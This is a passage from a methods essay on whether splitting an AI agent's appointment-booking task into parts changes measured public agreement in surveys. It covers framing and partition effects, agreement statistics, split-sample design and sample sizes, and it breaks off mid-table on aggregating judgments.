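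The question "Should an agent book the appointment?" leaves out what would happen if the agent didn't. The patient might spend an hour on hold, ask a relative to book it or never get around to it. If the pollster mentions the agent's possible mistakes but none of these alternatives, the comparison is uneven.

### When naming parts has the opposite effect

Later experiments on unpacking gave less consistent results. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, note that Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) predicted the effect for three problems but found it for only two. In one of those two, people thought a trial more likely to end without a guilty verdict if the question spelled this out as "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". Without that wording, people may have forgotten that juries can fail to agree.

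Hadjichristidis and his co-authors tested 162 students in Britain and the United States. One question described a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pet. Some students got a version that named tarantulas, a typical thing for a child to hate, and others got one that named horses, an untypical one. Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56 percent with no example, 57 percent with a typical example and 45 percent with an untypical one. The examples made no difference when other students studied them in a word list beforehand instead of reading them in the question.

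In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) again found that naming typical examples had no effect and naming atypical ones lowered estimates. They suggest that people already think of typical examples when they hear a category's name. An atypical example makes people consider something they find improbable, and they seem to average it in instead of adding it on.

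Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found another reason for the reversal. Across six studies, describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when people already had those details in mind. The longer description was harder to take in, and people took that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely.

### Naming harms and benefits

For the appointment, this research suggests that mentioning a plausible but overlooked harm, such as an unexpected charge, would make trouble seem more likely and reduce support. Mentioning an overlooked benefit, such as an agent's ability to check for cancellations every few minutes and perhaps find a slot weeks earlier, should increase support. Mentioning a far-fetched harm, such as the agent booking a vet by mistake, might make the overall risk seem smaller, so a pollster who lists every conceivable danger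 could end up reassuring people.

Most of those experiments measured probabilities, so applying their results to support is an inference. Polling on the Affordable Care Act is more direct evidence. KFF found that support for the individual mandate rose after interviewers mentioned that most people would meet the requirement through their employer's insurance, and fell after interviewers mentioned that some people might have to buy insurance they did not want or could not afford.

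A drop in support can create or remove public agreement, depending on how high support was to begin with. Suppose that naming a harm reduces support by 20 percentage points, and that the consensus threshold is 70 percent. Support for the agent arranging the whole appointment falls from 50 to 30 percent, so 70 percent now oppose it and the public agrees that the agent should not do it. Support for the agent summarising symptoms falls from 75 to 55 percent, so the public no longer agrees about that task.

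The effect of added detail also depends on whether people care about the same things. If everyone would object to an unexpected charge but only some had thought of it, mentioning it leads the others to object too, which reduces within-task disagreement. Mentioning that the agent can pay extra for a faster appointment could increase disagreement, because some patients would welcome the option and others would think it unfair.

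### Spreading choices across the options on offer

In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probability estimates lean towards giving every listed category an equal share. The estimates therefore depend on how the categories are grouped, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by treating the categories as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know. People do something similar when they divide up money.

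In an experiment in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), people divided hypothetical donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund received an average of 21 percent when all five funds appeared in a single list, and 55 percent when the four local funds appeared under a "local" heading.

In the 2020 paper *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues repeated another of that team's experiments. They asked 121 people at Wesleyan University, mostly students, how the university should divide its financial aid among families with different incomes. People who saw five income brackets up to $75,000 and one above it gave 94.7 percent of the money to families earning $75,000 or less. Those who saw a single bracket up to $75,000 and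 five above it gave the same families 49.4 percent.

The participants knew that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could give any bracket nothing or everything. Wesleyan students had also recently debated and protested about financial aid, so many of them probably had firm views. The effect was still clear in a second experiment, where the researchers showed people both sets of brackets and had them pick one using the last digit of their student number.

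The answer options in a survey about appointments could cause the same problem. Suppose a pollster asks people to divide 100 future appointments between "the patient books" and "an agent books", and each answer is 60 percent the person's real preference and 40 percent an equal split between the options. Someone who wants no agent involvement would then give agents 20 appointments, and someone who wants agents to do everything would give them 80.

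Now suppose the pollster replaces "an agent books" with three options: the agent suggests a time, books with approval, or books alone. Three of the four options now involve an agent, so splitting the appointments equally among the options would give agents 75 instead of 50. The same two people now give agents 30 and 90 appointments. Average support for involving an agent has risen from 50 to 60 percent, though neither person has changed their mind. In both versions, the two people's views also look closer than they are.

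Splitting the appointment into five parts might also make mixed arrangements more common, because people who have to assign each part to either the patient or the agent may feel that both should get something. But mixed arrangements would become common even without that feeling, since 30 of the 32 ways to assign five parts are mixed. People who answered at random would choose a mixture 94 percent of the time. A high share of mixed answers is therefore weak evidence that people want to share the work. Those who do want to share it may still disagree about who should do which part.

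Partition dependence can also affect which single option people choose. Xing and colleagues describe a study in which primary care providers were less likely to choose aggressive treatments when the researchers grouped these treatments together than when they listed each one. Opinion researchers have also looked for this effect. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans constructed both the actual and the ideal distribution of US wealth, using either equal fifths of the population or groups of unequal size, which the researchers assigned at random.

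The effect is more reliable in some experiments than in others. Xing and colleagues cite three failed attempts to reproduce an experiment in which people chose candies from bowls, although another team reports replicating the paper that experiment came from. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four experiments with 603 Americans, in which only the wording suggested the categories. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven.

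Most of the original results held up, but the effects were weaker. In an editor's summary of the replication, *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, Espinosa (2025) reports that seven of the replication's eleven estimates were smaller than the originals and only one was consistent with them. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for the effect in the one experiment where people made a choice instead of estimating a probability. This is a reason for caution in applying these findings to surveys, which often ask people to choose.

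Fox and colleagues found that the effect was weaker among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences. Tax preparers who schedule appointments every week should therefore be harder to influence than members of the public who have never used an AI agent.

### Agreeing on principles but not on cases

In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg asked voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, about general principles such as majority rule and the right of minorities to criticise the majority. More than nine in ten accepted each principle. But when asked about specific applications, only about 44 percent would have let a communist give a speech in their city, and about 79 percent would have allowed only taxpayers to vote in a local referendum on tax-funded projects.

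Herbert McClosky reported a similar pattern in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964). About 89 percent of the general public said they believed in free speech for everyone, whatever their views. Yet about half thought a book containing wrong political views did not deserve to be published. Fewer than one in five people active in party politics thought so.

Principles are easy to endorse because they leave out what else might be at stake. Nearly everyone might agree that a booking agent should do what its patient wants. But they might disagree about a patient who wants the agent to exaggerate his symptoms to get an earlier slot, which raises questions of honesty and of fairness to the person who would be pushed back. McClosky's activists may have been more consistent because they had more practice at applying their principles.

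But these researchers deliberately asked about difficult cases. If Prothro and Grigg had asked about a speech by a popular local doctor, agreement would probably have stayed high. Rejecting a particular application of a principle also doesn't always contradict it, because someone in 1960 could have valued free speech but thought national security mattered more. The studies show that agreement on a principle may not extend to particular cases, but they cannot show how often this happens.

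Surveys about AI have found a similar gap. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues note in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022) that earlier polls had found Americans generally supportive of AI, but had found little support for using it to screen job applications or score people's credit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that such seemingly contradictory views could change quickly as people learn more about what AI does. The polls are now old. They also measured support rather than how much people agreed with each other, and low support for a use of AI can mean that most people agree in opposing it.

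### Agreeing on cases but not on reasons

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin describe the opposite pattern in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), a history and defence of reasoning from cases. In the 1970s, Jonsen served on an eleven-member US national commission on the ethics of research with human subjects, and Toulmin worked for it as a consultant. The members had very different religious and professional backgrounds, but they usually agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable, and disagreed much more when they explained why.

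The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people can agree on a particular question without agreeing on the theory behind it, and that judges routinely do so. For example, people can support the same protection for an endangered species even if some want to protect it because it is useful to humans and others because they think it has value of its own.

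In the same way, three people might all let an agent book a visit for the man with the sore knee. The first approves because cancelling is free, the second because the man asked for it, and the third because a mistake would do little harm. They can agree on this case without agreeing on a rule for all patients.

Such agreement can disappear when the facts change. If the clinic introduces a cancellation fee, the first person may object while the other two still approve. A survey that recorded only their original answers would not show that they might disagree. People's reasons therefore matter to anyone applying their answers to new cases, including AI companies, which guide their models with both principles and examples.

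The evidence for this pattern is also less systematic than that from the civil liberties surveys. The commission was a small group that met for several years and could revise its recommendations until most members accepted them, while survey respondents usually see a fixed description for less than a minute. The commissioners' long discussions may have contributed as much to their agreement as their focus on cases did. Sunstein made a legal and philosophical argument and did not measure how often people agree.

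Sunstein also recognised that the reverse happens. For example, people who all endorse equality may disagree about what it requires. The two patterns are compatible because they tend to involve different kinds of cases. Moving from a rule to a case should increase agreement when people disagree mainly about the facts, but reduce it when they must choose between values they all hold but rank differently.

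### Why the parts of the health law were more popular

Several of these explanations could apply to the Affordable Care Act. Many people had an incomplete picture of what the law contained. Questions about tax credits and clear benefit summaries named a benefit without saying what it would cost. The law was also closely associated with President Obama and the Democrats, so people asked about the law could express their view of him or the party instead.

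The polls cannot show how much each explanation contributed, because researchers did not randomly vary whether a question named the law, described its contents or mentioned its costs.

Party loyalty complicates the comparison between the health law and AI. A pollster can ask about tax credits for small businesses without mentioning the law, and so avoid some of the hostility towards it. But a question about delegating to AI has to mention AI, or something very like it. People who distrust AI companies may therefore say no to the whole appointment and to all five of its parts. Choudhuri and colleagues found that some of the software developers they surveyed tended to accept more AI autonomy than others, whatever the task. If the public is similar, splitting an AI task into parts may reveal less hidden agreement than splitting the health law did.

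### No single direction

The same change to a question can increase or reduce agreement, depending on what respondents know and want.

| Change to the question | Agreement may rise if | Agreement may fall if | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify what the agent does | People want the same thing but picture different agents | Each person has been picturing the agent they prefer | A polling firm's study of AI, with related academic work on AI terms |
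| Name harms or benefits | People had overlooked something they would all care about | People value it differently, or it weakens an existing majority | Medical and everyday probability judgements, health polling |
| Offer more options or parts | People drift towards the same even split | People choose different mixtures | Charity, financial aid and forecasting experiments |
| Replace a rule with a case | The facts settle the dispute | The case brings shared values into conflict | Civil liberties surveys, medical ethics and law |

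Theory therefore does not predict whether finer descriptions will raise or lower agreement. Even the two AI studies in the first row did not compare a whole task with its parts. The size of the effects is just as hard to predict. Regrouping income brackets moved 45 percent of a financial aid budget, and naming extra diagnoses raised recommendations for a scan by 12 percentage points, but adding a typical example to a question about pets made almost no difference.

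Splitting the appointment into five questions is also likely to have several effects at once. It makes clearer what the agent would do, but it also draws attention to a payment without permission and gives people more opportunities to choose a mixture. Some of these effects could cancel each other out, so an unchanged level of agreement would not prove that the description had no influence.

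## Comparing agreement between broad and fine descriptions

To test whether splitting the appointment increases agreement, a researcher has to compare the answers to one question with those to five. The comparison can mislead even if the questions are good, because some common measures of agreement change with the number of questions or respondents.

### Five measures and what they miss

| Measure | Formula |
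|---|---|
| Share on the larger side | max(y, n − y) ÷ n |
| Variance | s² = Σ(x − m)² ÷ (n − 1) |
| Van der Eijk's agreement score | A = Σ w × U × [1 − (S − 1) ÷ (K − 1)] |
| Krippendorff's alpha | α = 1 − D ÷ E |
| Intraclass correlation | B ÷ (B + W) |

If y out of n respondents say yes, the share on the larger side is the greater of y/n and 1 − y/n. With a consensus threshold of 70 percent, a majority of 71 percent counts as consensus but one of 69 percent does not. The share does not measure how strongly people feel. On a scale with more than two answers, it also depends on where the researcher draws the line between yes and no. The choice of cutoff also affects results based on averages. Shao and colleagues found that 46.1 percent of tasks had an average rating above 3 out of 5, but only 7.1 percent averaged 4 or more.

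Variance takes into account answers across the whole scale. It is the average squared distance between each answer and the mean answer, apart from a small correction for sample size. But very different patterns of answers can have the same variance. On a five-point scale, the variance is 1 if 75 percent of people choose 3 and the rest divide equally between 1 and 5. It is also 1 if half choose 2 and half choose 4, although no answer then has a majority.

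Variance also treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose the scale runs from 1 ("none of the task") to 5 ("all of it"). If half of the people who read a short description choose 1 and half choose 3, the variance is 1. If half of those who read a longer description choose 4 and half choose 5, the variance is 0.25, so they seem more united. But going from "a lot" (4) to "all of it" might mean giving up the final say. If people feel that this step is three times as large as the others, 5 should count as 7. The variance for the longer description then becomes 2.25, and its readers seem more divided. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) reports earlier research showing that rescaling answers while keeping their order can reverse virtually all findings from such scales.

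The political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed his agreement score, A, in 2001. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer, 0 if people spread evenly across the scale, and −1 if half choose each extreme. To calculate it, a researcher divides the answers into layers. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people choose the middle of a five-point scale and 10 choose each of the other answers. The bottom layer contains 10 people from each of the five answers, an even spread, so it scores 0. The remaining 50 people all chose the middle answer, so their layer scores 1. Each layer counts in proportion to its size, so A is 0.5.

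In the formula, w is a layer's share of all respondents, S is the number of different answers in the layer, and K is the number of answers on the scale. U lowers the score when there are gaps between the chosen answers, and is 1 when there are none. To calculate U for a layer with gaps, the researcher takes every set of three answers on the scale of which people chose exactly two. G is the number of sets in which the unchosen answer lies between the chosen ones, and N is the number in which it lies to one side. In this notation, the formula that Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) give in *Quantifying Polarization* is:

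U = [(K − 2) × N − (K − 1) × G] ÷ [(K − 2) × (N + G)]

If half of the public chooses 2 and half chooses 4, the distribution has only one layer. N is 2 and G is 1, so U is 2/9 and A is about 0.17. If 75 percent choose 3 and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5, A is about 0.52. Both distributions have a variance of 1, so A distinguishes between them and variance does not.

Di Martino and colleagues tested A on simulated opinions and found it very sensitive to the distance between two peaks. It did not detect two peaks when they were fairly close, but did when they were further apart. The even split between 2 and 4 has the same problem. A is above zero, which normally suggests a single peak, even though nobody chose 3. If the two camps moved to 1 and 5, A would fall to −1. This sensitivity helps a researcher who considers wider disagreement worse, but not one who only wants to know whether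 there are two camps.

A also does not show which answer people prefer. Ruedin (2023), in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, calculates A for Dutch respondents who placed the Labour Party on a seven-point scale. The most common position was 7, and A was 0.61. A was also 0.61 in another example, where the most common position was 5. Ruedin therefore recommends reporting a measure of the typical answer as well. A requires at least three possible answers, so it does not work for yes-or-no questions.

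No single score can replace the full set of answers. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) compares measures of polarisation using all of the about 4.6 million ways 100 people can be distributed across a five-point scale. Researchers can avoid many arguments about measures by publishing how many people chose each answer.

Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation show whether people draw the same distinctions between tasks. For alpha, D is the average squared difference between two people's answers about the same task, and E is the average squared difference between any two answers in the survey. For the intraclass correlation, B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance within them.

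These two measures are not useful when the whole appointment is the only task. Every pair of answers is then about the same task, so D equals E and alpha is 0 even if 99 percent of people agree.

In the invented figures, alpha for the three popular parts is only about 0.03, because their levels of support are so similar. Adding the two unpopular parts, choosing the clinic and paying without asking, raises it to about 0.37. In a large sample, the intraclass correlation is almost the same as alpha in both cases. A pollster could therefore raise either measure by adding a part that nearly everyone rejects, even if people's views of the other parts stayed the same. For the same reason, the low alphas that Lubars and Tan obtained do not show that people were evenly divided about each task.

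### When raw and chance-corrected agreement differ

Alpha is one of several measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Making this correction can affect measured agreement more than changing the task description does, as a small study of AI customer-service agents illustrates.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a colleague separately judged 120 simulated conversations about airline or retail requests. One question was whether the agent had complied with the company's policy, and they gave the same answer for 65.0 percent of the conversations. They then met and agreed on a clearer criterion, under which an agent complied if the final outcome did, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. When they separately judged all the conversations again, they agreed on 74.2 percent.

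Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance, fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Its formula is (P − C) ÷ (1 − C), where P is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportion of yes answers but assigned them at random. Both raters said "compliant" more often the second time, so they were more likely to agree by chance.

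Gwet's AC1 has the same formula but calculates C as 2a(1 − a), where a is the average of the two raters' proportions of yes answers. This version of C gets smaller as the answers become more one-sided. The values of C in this table follow from Im's published figures.

| | Original criterion | Clearer criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Chance agreement (kappa) | 49% | 63% |
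| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Chance agreement (AC1) | 49% | 36% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

The clearer criterion improved agreement a little, greatly or not at all, depending on the measure, which is why researchers should choose their measure before seeing the results. The study had only two raters, who had discussed the criterion with each other, so it cannot show how much a clearer description would improve agreement among the public.

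For a single question about public support, correcting agreement for chance removes the information the pollster wants. Suppose a clearer description raises support for a proposal from 50 to 80 percent. The probability that two randomly chosen people give the same answer rises from 50 to 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²). The correction subtracts all of this agreement as chance, so the corrected agreement is zero both before and after. The raw share of supporters is the right measure of whether most people support a proposal, while chance-corrected measures are better for finding out whether people would sort a list of tasks in the same way.

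On an ordered scale, researchers also need to give partial credit for similar answers. A handbook chapter, *Agreement for Ordinal, Interval, & Ratio Ratings*, warns that basic kappa can greatly understate agreement on such scales because it treats neighbouring answers as no closer than the two extremes. Under basic kappa, someone who wants an agent to do "a lot" of a task disagrees as much with someone who wants it to do "all of it" as with someone who wants it to do nothing.

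### Counting the parts

The invented public agrees on four of the appointment's five parts at a 70 percent threshold, so a journalist might write that it agrees on 80 percent of the task.

One of the four agreements is against delegation, since 85 percent reject an agent that pays without asking. Agreement on four of the five parts therefore does not mean that the public wants an agent to do 80 percent of the task. The only contested part, choosing the clinic, may also matter more to patients than all the others, because it determines who will treat them and how far they have to travel.

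The count also depends heavily on the threshold:

| Consensus threshold | Parts with agreement | In favour of delegation | Against delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0 |

The public can appear to agree on everything or on almost nothing, depending on the threshold the pollster chooses for counting agreement. Publishing results for several thresholds shows this, and listing agreements for and against delegation separately keeps readers from mistaking one for the other. None of these counts shows how many people would accept delegating all five parts together.

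Pollsters can also weight each part by its importance. Suppose a pollster divides 100 points among the parts before the survey: 45 for choosing the clinic, 30 for paying, 15 for summarising symptoms, and 5 each for finding clinics and comparing times. At the 70 percent threshold, the parts with agreement are worth 55 of the 100 points, and 30 of those 55 come from paying, where the agreement is against delegation.

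Weights also stop a pollster from inflating the count by replacing "find clinics" with four uncontroversial steps. If the four steps share the original 5 points, the total stays at 55. But the weights are a judgement, and a pollster who gave 90 points to choosing the clinic could report almost no agreement. Pollsters should therefore set the weights before anyone sees the answers.

### Averaging the parts

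Averaging each person's five-point ratings of a task's parts nearly always makes the public look more united when the spread of these averages is compared with the spread of ratings for the whole task.

Suppose one patient gives finding clinics a 5 and choosing a clinic a 1, while another gives the opposite ratings. Both average 3, so they appear to agree perfectly, although they disagree as much as possible about each part.

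If answers about each part have a variance of s², and the correlation between any two parts is r, the variance of a person's average over k parts is:

s² × [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

If answers about each of a task's five parts have a variance of 1.25, close to the within-task variance that Shao and colleagues estimated, and a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the variance of their averages is 1.25 × 2.2 ÷ 5, or 0.55. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls from 1.12 to 0.74, even if answers about the whole task vary as much as answers about each part and nobody has changed their mind.

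This could be enough to create an apparent consensus. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 63 percent of people fall within one point of the overall average when the standard deviation is 1.12, and about 82 percent when it is 0.74. A researcher who defined agreement as at least 70 percent of people falling within a point of the average would find agreement only after splitting the task.

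The size of the reduction depends on the correlation, r. If each person rates all five parts the same, r is 1 and averaging makes no difference. If ratings of different parts are unrelated, r is 0 and the standard deviation falls to 0.50. Averaging therefore reduces the standard deviation most when people distinguish most between the parts, which is also when an average is least informative.

Averaging answers is appropriate when several questions measure the same attitude, such as general trust in AI, because random errors tend to cancel out. But the parts of the appointment are different proposals, and a patient who accepts one and rejects another has not made an error. For these, the researcher should calculate the variance for each part and then average the variances. In this example, this gives 1.25 both before and after splitting.

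The number of questions can also affect whether a public seems to have two camps. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) examines political attitudes in 155 countries, partly with the dip statistic, which measures how far a set of answers departs from having a single peak. For social liberalism, the statistic correlated at −0.71 with the number of questions people in a country typically answered, so publics that answered fewer questions tended to look more divided. The paper attributes this to the small number of possible scores. One five-point question has five possible results with gaps between them, and the dip statistic partly reflects these gaps rather than separate camps. An average of five such questions has 21 possible results, so the gaps are smaller.

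### Asking fewer people about each part

Surveys with more questions often get fewer answers to each one. This can also produce false agreement, because a small group is more likely to lean one way by chance. The table shows what would happen if opinion were evenly split and the pollster asked randomly chosen people.

| Respondents | Average size of the majority | Chance that at least 80% agree |
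|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 62% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 59% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 56% | Less than 0.01% |

With five respondents, there are 32 equally likely combinations of yes and no, and at least four people give the same answer in 12 of them, or 37.5 percent.

A pollster with 50 respondents could ask all of them about the whole appointment, or ask ten different people about each of its five parts. If opinion is evenly split on the whole task and on every part, the whole task will almost never reach an 80 percent threshold for agreement, but there is a 44 percent chance that at least one part will. The pollster might then mistake this chance result for agreement revealed by splitting the task.

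Lubars and Tan had about five answers for each version of a task, and Shao and colleagues had at most about eight per task on average. If 85 percent of the public held the same view, at least four people in a sample of five would agree 84 percent of the time. But this would also happen 37.5 percent of the time if opinion were evenly split, so four matching answers out of five are only weak evidence of agreement.

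Wheeler and colleagues had about 58 answers per task, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. They avoided comparing individual tasks partly because of these small numbers and partly because they had chosen the tasks to cover common activities rather than to vary any particular feature.

### An experiment that isolates granularity

A split-sample experiment randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, any difference in answers that is too large to be chance must come from the version. To isolate the effect of granularity, researchers need three groups.

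| Group | What people read | What they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | A one-line description of the appointment | One question |
| Whole task with detail | The same line and a list of all five parts | One question |
| Parts | The same line and the same list | One question about each part |

Comparing the whole-task group with the detail group shows the effect of adding detail. The detail group and the parts group read the same words, so comparing them shows the effect of splitting.

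Without the detail group, the results would be hard to interpret. Unlike the one-line description, the list includes the fact that the agent will pay without asking. If the parts group were more hostile to the agent, researchers could not tell whether this was because people had given separate answers or because they had learned about the payment.

All three groups need the same response scale. The question "How much of this should an agent do?" works for a whole appointment but makes little sense for pressing a payment button. A scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable" works for both. The scale should also have the same number of points for every group, since some measures depend on it. Ruedin notes that the midpoint of Leik's measure of dispersion, an alternative to van der Eijk's score, changes with the number of possible answers.

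The two groups that judged the whole appointment should then answer the questions about its parts, and the parts group should answer the question about the whole. Researchers can then compare the detail group and the parts group directly, because both have read the same list and answered the same question about the whole task, and they differ only in whether they judged the parts first. If people who judged the parts first agree with each other more about the whole, splitting the task has changed their opinions as well as how researchers measure them.

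The follow-up answers also show how the same person responds to both versions. But people like to be consistent, so someone who has just rejected the whole appointment may reject parts they would otherwise have accepted. The main results should therefore come from each group's initial questions where possible.

Im's two raters judged whether the agent in each conversation had handled the request correctly, complied with policy and been right to change or not change the customer's records. In the initial round they agreed on 84, 65 and 75 percent of conversations respectively, so policy was the hardest to agree on. Im defined an overall success as a yes on all three and did not ask the raters for an overall verdict, so the study cannot show whether they would have agreed more or less about the whole.

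Before collecting any answers, the researchers should publish their list of parts, consensus threshold, main measure and importance weights. They could get the weights by asking a separate group what matters most, although earlier research on partition dependence suggests those answers will lean towards equal weights. They could also base the weights on the survey's purpose. A consumer regulator, for example, might give most of the weight to the payment.

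The parts group also has more questions to answer, so its members might get bored or think harder than the others. Researchers can reduce this difference by giving the other two groups enough unrelated questions to make their surveys about as long.

If people agree more when given added detail, and splitting the task into parts has no further effect, they had probably been picturing different agents. If the group given added detail stays divided but splitting produces large majorities on most parts, asking for a single verdict had hidden agreement. If that group is divided and people are also divided on most of the parts, a finer description is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

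### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 60 percent support for the whole task in one group and 70 percent in another. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting it if it exists, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is:

[1.96 × √(2q(1 − q)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + t(1 − t))]² ÷ (p − t)²

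Here p and t are the two levels of support, 0.6 and 0.7, and q is their average, 0.65. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power that the researchers chose. The formula gives about 356 people per group, or 1,068 for all three.

The researchers would need more people if they planned to test all three pairs of groups, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm rate among the three tests raises the requirement to about 475 people per group. Smaller differences also require much larger groups. Distinguishing 60 percent from 65 percent takes about 1,471 people per group, roughly four times as many as for a difference twice that size.

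These figures are for changes in support, not agreement. If support rose from 40 to 60 percent, the majority would switch sides but stay the same size. Researchers studying disagreement within a task could compare variances instead. With 356 people per group and answers that roughly follow a bell curve, they would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in variance from 1.25 to 0.93.

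An experiment on a single appointment would also not show whether the result applied to other tasks. A better design would include many tasks and give each person a mixture of versions, such as the whole of one task, a detailed version of another and the parts of a third. The researchers could then calculate alpha and the intraclass correlation for each level of detail, although both can rise just because some parts are much more popular than others.

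### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have varied only the level of detail in questions about delegating to AI. It is therefore unknown whether splitting these tasks into narrower ones would raise or lower measured public agreement, or by how much. The existing evidence comes from studies of other topics, or from studies of AI that also changed something else.

The closest experiment is about accepting an AI system's work rather than delegating to it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had university students write a short proposal and gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One randomly chosen group could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. Another group had to accept or reject each suggestion separately.

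Making separate decisions had little visible effect on whether students accepted everything. In the group with the all-or-some choice, 20 of 62 students (32.3 percent) accepted everything, compared with 20 of 65 (30.8 percent) in the group that decided on each suggestion. The margin of error for this difference is about 16 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two groups also had different response options. In the all-or-some group, a software error prevented students who wanted to accept some suggestions from selecting more than one, so the researchers treated that group's results only as background.

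Another group of 64 students had to write a reason for each decision, and only 10 of them (15.6 percent) accepted every suggestion. This group accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent among students who decided on each suggestion without giving reasons. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many sound suggestions they accepted. Separate questions may therefore not be enough to make people consider each part separately.

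Response times support this explanation. Among students who decided on each suggestion without giving reasons, those who accepted everything typically took 53 seconds for all eight decisions, or about seven seconds each, while the others took about two minutes. A pollster who splits a task should check for people who quickly give the same answer to every part. If many do, apparent agreement across the parts could just be inattention. But students may be more careless with a classroom exercise than patients would be about their own appointments.

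Another experiment, registered as *Human AI Collaboration Preferences*, planned to ask 300 to 500 online workers how they would like to work with AI on writing tasks. The researchers varied the difficulty of the tasks through the instructions, which ranged from very little guidance to a template with detailed examples. This is not a clean test of granularity. A detailed template makes a report easier to write, so people's preferences could change for that reason rather than because they understood the task better.

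In *Finer Granularity Means Better Data*, Murphy and Parsons randomly varied the level of detail in the interface of a crowdsourcing project, where members of the public contribute data. They measured how complete and correct the data were and how much people took part. Their experiment is a useful precedent for randomising granularity and for checking whether finer questions discourage people from taking part. Their measure of correctness doesn't apply to delegation, however, because there is no correct answer to whether someone wants an agent to choose their clinic.

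The missing experiment would not have to be expensive. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 289 people received $10 each to judge nine tasks, which produced 2,601 sets of answers for less than $3,000 in payments. If the survey had also randomly shown people each task at one of three levels of detail, it would have collected about 867 sets of answers per level. That is only about 19 per task at each level, too few to study tasks individually, but the survey could have estimated the average effect of the level of detail across all 45 tasks. The cost would have been somewhat higher because questions about a task's parts take longer to answer.

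## Combining answers about parts into a verdict on the whole task

Separate poll results for each part of a task, even if accurate, cannot show how many people accept the whole task, because they do not show whether the same people accept each part. Suppose 60 percent of patients would let an agent choose the clinic and 60 percent would let it pay. If these are the same people, 60 percent accept both steps. If the 40 percent who object to one step are entirely different people from the 40 percent who object to the other, only 20 percent accept both, even though each step has majority support.

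### The limits on joint support

Joint support is the share of people who accept every part. It can't be higher than support for the least popular part, because anyone who accepts every part accepts that one.

The lowest possible figure comes from counting objections. Anyone who doesn't accept all the parts must object to at least one, so the most people drop out when nobody objects to more than one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares that accept each of k parts, joint support is at least:

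1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₖ)] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)

The share of people who accept every part of a task is at least 100 percent minus the sum of the percentages who object to each part, or zero if that result is negative. In the invented appointment figures, 10 percent object to the agent finding clinics, 15 percent to it comparing times and 25 percent to it summarising symptoms. At most 50 percent can object to one or more of these, so at least 50 percent accept all three.

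| What the agent does | Lowest possible joint support | Highest possible joint support |
|---|---|---|
| Finds clinics and compares times | 75% | 85% |
| Also summarises symptoms | 50% | 75% |
| Also chooses the clinic | 0% | 35% |
| Also pays without asking | 0% | 15% |

Each of the three popular parts passes a 70 percent consensus threshold, but the share of people who accept all three might fall below it. At most 15 percent accept all five parts, so most of the 50 percent who accepted the whole task probably pictured an agent that asks before paying.

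The lower limit on the share of people who accept every part falls quickly as the number of parts grows. If 80 percent accept each part, at least 60 percent accept both parts of a two-part task, but the minimum is 20 percent for four parts and zero for five. With five parts, average support per part must exceed 90 percent to guarantee that a majority accepts them all.

### Majorities that contradict each other

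Some surveys ask about the reasons for delegating a task rather than about its steps, and the majority answers can conflict. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They all think the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay.

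| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
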